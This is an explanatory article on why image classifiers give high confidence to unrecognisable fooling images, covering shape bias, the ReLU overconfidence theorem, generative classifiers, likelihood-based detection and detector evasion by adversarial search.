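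No published study appears to have measured both texture bias and susceptibility to CPPN images in the same networks. The closest work concerns altered photographs. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations have a stronger shape bias than standard ones and do better on silhouettes and stylised images. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports that networks with a stronger shape bias usually coped better with changes of style but worse with noise, and that raising the shape bias did not by itself make a network more robust.

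A cleaner comparison would use two networks with the same design that differ only in their bias. Geirhos's team has already trained two such ResNet-50s. The one trained on ordinary ImageNet follows shape in 22% of its decisions, and the one trained on the stylised version does so in 81%. Someone could run the same CPPN search against both, after checking each network's confidence on ordinary photographs. If repeated motifs are effective because of their texture, the second network should be harder to fool, or the search should produce pictures with fewer repeated parts and more of an outline.

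## Why is a classifier confident about images unlike its training data?

An ordinary classifier can be confident about strange images because it trains only on photographs, while the softmax formula gives a confidence score for every possible image. Training does nothing to lower these scores for images far from the photographs, and in some networks the confidence provably approaches 100% as the input moves further away. An evolved picture could therefore score 99.6% for "baseball" whether or not the network relies on its stitches. This is the main alternative to the idea that the patterns are learned features.

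### Dividing up all possible images

Nguyen and colleagues describe AlexNet as a discriminative model. It learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given image $x$, which amounts to drawing boundaries that divide all possible images among the classes. An image can therefore be deep inside the "baseball" region and still be far from every photograph of a baseball.

A generative model instead learns $p(x, y)$, the joint probability of images and labels. From this it can also compute $p(x)$, the probability of the image itself. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that generative models may be harder to fool, because a system could discount a confident label whenever $p(x)$ is low. They couldn't test the idea because the generative models of the time didn't scale to ImageNet.

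A toy example shows the difference. Suppose a classifier only has to tell baseballs from golf balls, and it receives two measurements of each picture, redness $r$ and roundness $c$. A typical baseball has $r = 1$, a typical golf ball has $r = 0$, and both have $c = 1$. A linear classifier trained on such pictures might learn

$$z_{\text{baseball}} - z_{\text{golf}} = 6r - 3, \qquad p(\text{baseball} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(6r - 3)}}$$

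Roundness is missing from the formula because it doesn't help to separate the two classes. For the generative version, suppose that the measurements for each kind of ball follow a bell curve around their typical values, with a standard deviation of about 0.41 for both redness and roundness. With equal numbers of the two balls, Bayes' rule then gives exactly the same confidences, but the model can also compute $p(x)$:

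| Picture | $r$ | $c$ | Confidence in "baseball" | $p(x)$, relative to a typical baseball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical golf ball | 0 | 1 | 4.7% | 1 |
| Halfway between the two | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.90 |
| Typical baseball | 1 | 1 | 95.3% | 1 |
| Red lines, no ball | 2 | 0 | 99.99% | 0.002 |
| More red lines, no ball | 3 | 0 | 99.99997% | 0.0000003 |

Confidence keeps rising as a picture moves away from the boundary, so red lines without a ball score higher than a real baseball. A picture unlike the photographs gets high confidence only if it is also far from the boundary. One with $r = 0.5$ and $c = 100$ is very unlike either ball, but it gets 50% because it lies on the boundary.

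In this example, the generative model improves on the linear classifier only if someone uses $p(x)$ as a separate check, because it is just as confident in the red lines.

In this example the confidence rises with a meaningful feature, because redness distinguishes the two balls, so the feature reading and its rival are both correct. But in a network with over 150,000 inputs, a search can also raise the score by adding up tiny contributions from pixels that don't form anything a person would connect with baseballs.

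### Linear behaviour

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks are vulnerable for much the same reason as the toy classifier, because designers build them from mostly linear parts to make them easy to train. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$, then raising each pixel with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowering each pixel with a negative weight by $\varepsilon$ increases the score by $\varepsilon m n$. With $n$ = 150,528 (an image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours), $\varepsilon$ = 0.007 and an invented $m$ of 0.01, the increase is about 10.5. That is most of the lead of 12.4 required for "baseball" to reach 99.6%, although each pixel has changed by only 0.7% of the brightness range. A search for fooling images doesn't limit how much each pixel can change, so it can raise the score much further.

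They tested whether confidence in meaningless inputs needs a clever search at all. They drew 10,000 images of random noise, showed them to several MNIST classifiers, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit more than 50%:

| MNIST classifier | Errors on noise | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| The same, with a separate yes-or-no output per class | 68% | 87.9% |
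| Softmax regression (no hidden layers) | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | 0% | – |

A maxout network is piecewise linear, like the more common networks described below. Softmax regression is linear until its last step, so a classifier doesn't have to be deep to have this problem. Using separate outputs eliminated some of the errors but not most of them, which suggests that competition between classes under softmax is only part of the cause.

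However, about two thirds of the noise values fell outside the range from 0 to 1 that MNIST images use, because they were drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The maxout network labeled 45.3% of its false positives on this noise "5" and none of them "8", whereas the evolved images of 2015 covered all ten digits.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried to make a classifier assign noise images to a chosen class by adding a single small step along the gradient to each image. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this worked 75.3% of the time on average and 24.7% of the time for "airplane", the hardest class. Repeating it with new noise soon gives a fooling image for any of the ten classes. They warn that the method may work less well with more classes, because a step towards one class can also raise the score of another.

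Two later papers dispute the linear explanation. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes a toy pair of image classes on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Following the classifier's gradient from an image of one class produces a genuine image of the other, so linear behaviour alone isn't enough to cause adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how often real networks change their slope along a path through image space, and found that they are unusually non-linear in the direction of adversarial examples. Both objections concern small changes to real images. They weaken the claim about inputs far from the data much less, and that claim has been proved for a large family of networks.

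### What the ReLU theorem proves

The proof comes from Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

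The argument has three steps:

1. Start from an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards along a straight line. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
2. In that region, the score for class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. Each score is now a straight line in $\alpha$ with slope $v_k \cdot x$.
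3. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of all the others without limit, so its softmax confidence approaches 100%.

If two classes have slopes of 3 and 2 and equal constants, the lead is $\alpha$. The confidence is then 73% at $\alpha = 1$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 10$.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights $v_k$ in any region. If the two leading classes did, the gap between their scores would stay constant however far the input moved, and the classifier's confidence in either would not approach 100%. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very mild because they find it hard to imagine ordinary training producing such a tie. Even under this condition, the result holds only for almost every direction.

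A more serious limitation is that the theorem requires $\alpha$ to grow without bound. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. To test valid images, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident in some class, which on CIFAR-10 took a median factor of 8.1, and then clipped the values back to the valid range. The network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the clipped images. On three other datasets, the share of such images was between 98.7% and 99.9%. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so the clipped images were mostly white with scattered coloured specks.

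The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, so it applies to networks like ResNet-50. It doesn't cover vision transformers, whose attention layers aren't piecewise linear. Yet ViT-B/16 was the network most easily fooled by static in the searches by Gupta and colleagues, so the property the theorem describes can't be the only cause.

RBF networks, by contrast, become less confident far from their training data. Their scores are sums of bumps that are centred on training examples and fade with distance, so far from the data all the scores approach zero and the confidence spreads evenly over the classes. Hein and colleagues prove this as well, and it explains why the RBF network made no errors on noise. But RBF units don't cope well with ordinary variation in images, and Goodfellow and colleagues found deep RBF networks very hard to train.

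Hein and colleagues therefore kept the ReLU network and changed its training. Half of each training batch was blurred noise, for which the network had to spread its confidence evenly. In a stronger version, the training first altered each noise image to make the network as confident as possible. The table gives mean confidence in the top class for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where 10% is the lowest possible value:

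| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise | With altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Blurred noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Training on plain noise gave almost no protection against a search that started from noise, but training on altered noise gave a lot, without reducing accuracy on photographs. Much of the classifier's confidence about images far from its training data therefore comes from a gap in ordinary training. However, training on altered noise hardly changed the response to photographs of unfamiliar objects, and Hein and colleagues didn't test CPPN images, which have far more structure than blurred noise.

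### Fooling images without visible motifs

If the theory is right, a search should be able to find images that the classifier labels with high confidence even though they contain no stitches or buttons. Evolved images that look like static already suggest this, and two other methods give clearer evidence.

Nguyen and colleagues used gradient ascent to produce mostly unrecognisable pictures that AlexNet classified with 99.99% confidence. They started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise, with a standard deviation of 1/255 of the brightness range.

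Regularised versions gave more recognisable pictures. The simplest shrank the difference between the picture and the average by 1% at every step, so a change lasted only if the gradient kept renewing it. Other versions also blurred the picture slightly and set the faintest fifth of its pixels to zero. Different random starts gave different pictures of the same class.

The regularised pictures show that AlexNet's weights contain information about what the classes look like, but AlexNet can classify a picture with high confidence even when people can't see that information in it.

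SPOOF, the pixel-editing method of Gupta and colleagues, uses neither gradients nor a CPPN. It works as follows:

1. Start with a completely black image.
2. Pick a random pixel and one of its three colour channels.
3. Replace that value with a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Run the classifier. If the confidence in the target class has risen, keep the change; otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat until the classifier has scored 50,000 images.

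The table gives medians over the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the mean confidence for comparison:

| Network | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Pixels changed | Classes fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.9% | 75.4% | 2.35% | 89.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 79.5% | 1.25% | 96.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 3.62% | 100% |

For ResNet-50, 1.25% is roughly 630 of the 50,176 pixels, and the rest stay black. With the same number of queries per class, the CPPN search reached 81.8% on this network, so for a typical class, hundreds of coloured dots worked better than an orderly pattern.

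If half the classes on ResNet-50 are at 98% confidence or above and the mean is 79.5%, the other half must average about 61% or less. SPOOF fails to reach high confidence for a fair number of classes on the two convolutional networks, but almost never fails on ViT-B/16.

By a rough calculation, each accepted change raises the classifier's confidence only slightly. Going from 0.1%, an even share among a thousand classes, to 98.0% raises the log-odds by about 10.8, which over some 630 accepted changes is about 0.017 per change on average. Goodfellow and colleagues' account would roughly predict such a tiny gain from each dot, because many small contributions add up to a large one. But the contributions may also interact, and this calculation doesn't show whether they do.

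The result doesn't depend on a black background. SPOOF also reached high confidence starting from a white canvas, though more slowly. It did worst starting from random pixels, where ResNet-50 was the hardest model to fool. On MNIST it brought LeNet to 99.68% confidence, but it had to change 21% of the pixels, so the image was no longer nearly empty.

SPOOF is good evidence that a classifier can be highly confident without features a person can see. The dots may still be meaningful to the network. Early layers of these classifiers respond to small contrasts of colour and brightness, and a few hundred well-placed dots could imitate a fine texture that the network associates with the class. Gupta and colleagues didn't test whether SPOOF images made for one network fool another, which would help show whether the images rely on a feature that networks share or a quirk of one set of weights.

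The stitches on the evolved baseball may still matter despite the SPOOF result, since one image can raise the baseball score with stitches and another with dots. But the result does rule out the argument that the confidence must come from the stitches because nothing else in the picture could explain it. Patterns that recur across runs and transfer between networks are better evidence that CPPN images contain features the classifier learned.

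### Do generative classifiers solve the problem?

Since 2015, image generators have become good enough to be used to classify photographs. A generative classifier estimates $p(x \mid y)$, how probable the image $x$ would be if it belonged to class $y$, and picks the class with the highest estimate.

There are two reasons to expect generative classifiers to do better. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) points out that softmax confidences always add up to 1, but the values of $p(x \mid y)$ don't have to. They can all be low, which would indicate that the image fits none of the classes. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) argues that a generative model has to account for the whole input, not just a few convenient features. In the baseball example, it has to learn that baseballs are round even though roundness doesn't separate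 them from golf balls.

In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2023), Jaini, Clark and Geirhos turned three text-to-image models into classifiers. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture, they added noise to it and had the model reconstruct it once for each class, using the prompt "A bad photo of a" followed by the class name. They then chose the class with the closest reconstruction. The third model, Parti, generates a picture piece by piece and directly gives $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of picture $x$ given class $y$.

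On images whose shape and texture point to different classes, all three followed shape about as often as people do:

| Classifier | Decisions that follow shape | Accuracy on distorted or unusual images |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% |
| Parti | 92% | 58% |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with diffusion-style noise | 78% | 43% |
| People | 96% | – |

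The ResNet-50 with noise is an ordinary discriminative classifier, so a large part of the shape bias probably comes from the noise. Noise hides fine texture more than outlines, so a network trained on noisy images has to rely on what remains. But Parti isn't a diffusion model and still followed shape 92% of the time, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The three generators also differ from ResNet-50 in size, training data and use of language. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) notes that most recent work on generative classifiers has used diffusion models, and that it is unclear whether other kinds share their good properties.

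A strong shape bias should make a picture of stitches without a ball less convincing as a baseball. But Jaini and colleagues didn't test fooling images. Their method also always picks the best of the listed classes, as a softmax classifier does, so it would still have to assign the evolved baseball to one of them. Given a photograph of a rock in which people see a face, their generative models reconstructed a face in the right place. A generative classifier might similarly label the more suggestive CPPN images as the objects they resemble.

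*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) provides a more direct test. It trained one network both to classify images and to model their probability. The researchers started from noise and changed it until a model's confidence in "car" exceeded 90%. An ordinary classifier reached that level on unstructured noise, while the joint model produced recognisable parts of cars. This is what the 2015 explanation predicts, although the evidence consists of example pictures for one class.

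Other results suggest that the distinction between discriminative and generative models only partly explains this confidence. According to *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021), earlier work had shown that a classifier with adversarial training can generate images without a separate generative model. Such a classifier is still discriminative, so unrecognisable images aren't an inevitable result of learning $p(y \mid x)$. Generative models can also be fooled. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked one that misread only 0.88% of MNIST digits, and perturbations of up to a quarter of the brightness range raised its error rate to 97.5%. They concluded that being generative is not enough to make a model resistant, though their attack altered real digits and did not search for fooling images.

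### High likelihood for foreign images

The original proposal was to reject images with a low $p(x)$, and this turns out to have a serious flaw. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained generative models on one set of images and measured the likelihood of another. They report it in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode each pixel value, so a lower number means a more probable image. For Glow, a model that can compute the likelihood exactly, training on CIFAR-10 gave these results:

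| Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 |
| House numbers, which the model had never seen | 2.39 |
| An image of one constant colour | 0.59 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap between photographs and house numbers comes to about 3,300 bits per image. This means the model assigns a typical image of a house number roughly $2^{3300}$ times the probability of a typical photograph of the kind it trained on. Two other types of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five copies of Glow didn't fix it.

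Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of pixel values. Images of house numbers have about the same average colours as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so they fall near the centre of the distribution the model has learned. Making photographs greyer also raised their likelihood. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports more generally that likelihood rises as images get simpler, and that an image's file size after ordinary compression predicts most of the variation in likelihood. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) describes the same bias in diffusion models, and *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms it in rectified flow models, a newer family.

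This matters a great deal for regular fooling images because they are compressible. Many CPPN pictures have smooth areas and repeated motifs, so a generative model would probably rate them as more likely than real photographs. SPOOF images are almost entirely black, so they are close to the constant image at the bottom of the table. A filter that rejected images with low $p(x)$ would therefore probably reject static but accept both of these kinds of image. In the baseball example, $p(x)$ worked perfectly only because both measurements described the objects, whereas $p(x)$ from a model of raw pixels depends mostly on how well each pixel predicts its neighbours.

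A filter could also reject images whose likelihood is suspiciously high, or correct the likelihood for complexity, as the 2023 diffusion paper recommends. Either should help against the existing images, but a new search could add just enough fine detail to a CPPN picture to make it as complex as a photograph.

### Detecting images that people can't recognise

Detectors that work on the classifier itself don't need a model of $p(x)$. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, compared three of them on images that a classifier labels confidently but people mostly can't recognise. Unlike the evolved images, these start as correctly classified photographs, so some trace of the object may survive. The attack moves each image at least a set distance from the original while keeping the classifier's label the same. At the largest distance, a second network still classified 48.5% of the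 CIFAR-10 images correctly. In a pilot with five people, recognition fell from 85% on the originals to 8%. Participants chose "cannot tell" in 83% of cases, but that figure comes from only 12 judgements.

Borji tested two detectors, one that flags images with low softmax confidence and one that uses an energy score calculated from the class scores. He set each to raise a false alarm on 5% of ordinary images. Both caught 0% of the altered images on a ResNet-18. This is almost guaranteed, because the attack works by increasing the classifier's support for the label. The same would be true of evolved images, since a fitness function that rewards confidence selects for images that pass a confidence check.

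The third detector measures the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes, relative to their normal spread. It caught 100% of the altered images on the ResNet-18, compared with 70% of house numbers. So the features that the last layer uses to compute the class scores are abnormal, even though the scores look normal. On a small vision transformer, the detector caught only 43–50%.

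The 100% detection rate also depends on the attacker ignoring the detector. When Borji changed the attack to include a small penalty for Mahalanobis distance, detection on the ResNet-18 fell to 0%, while at least 99% of the attacks still succeeded. The altered images also evaded a second detector that Borji had fitted to different data, so an attacker doesn't need to know the detector's exact settings. Someone running an evolutionary search could try the same approach by subtracting the Mahalanobis distance from each picture's fitness.
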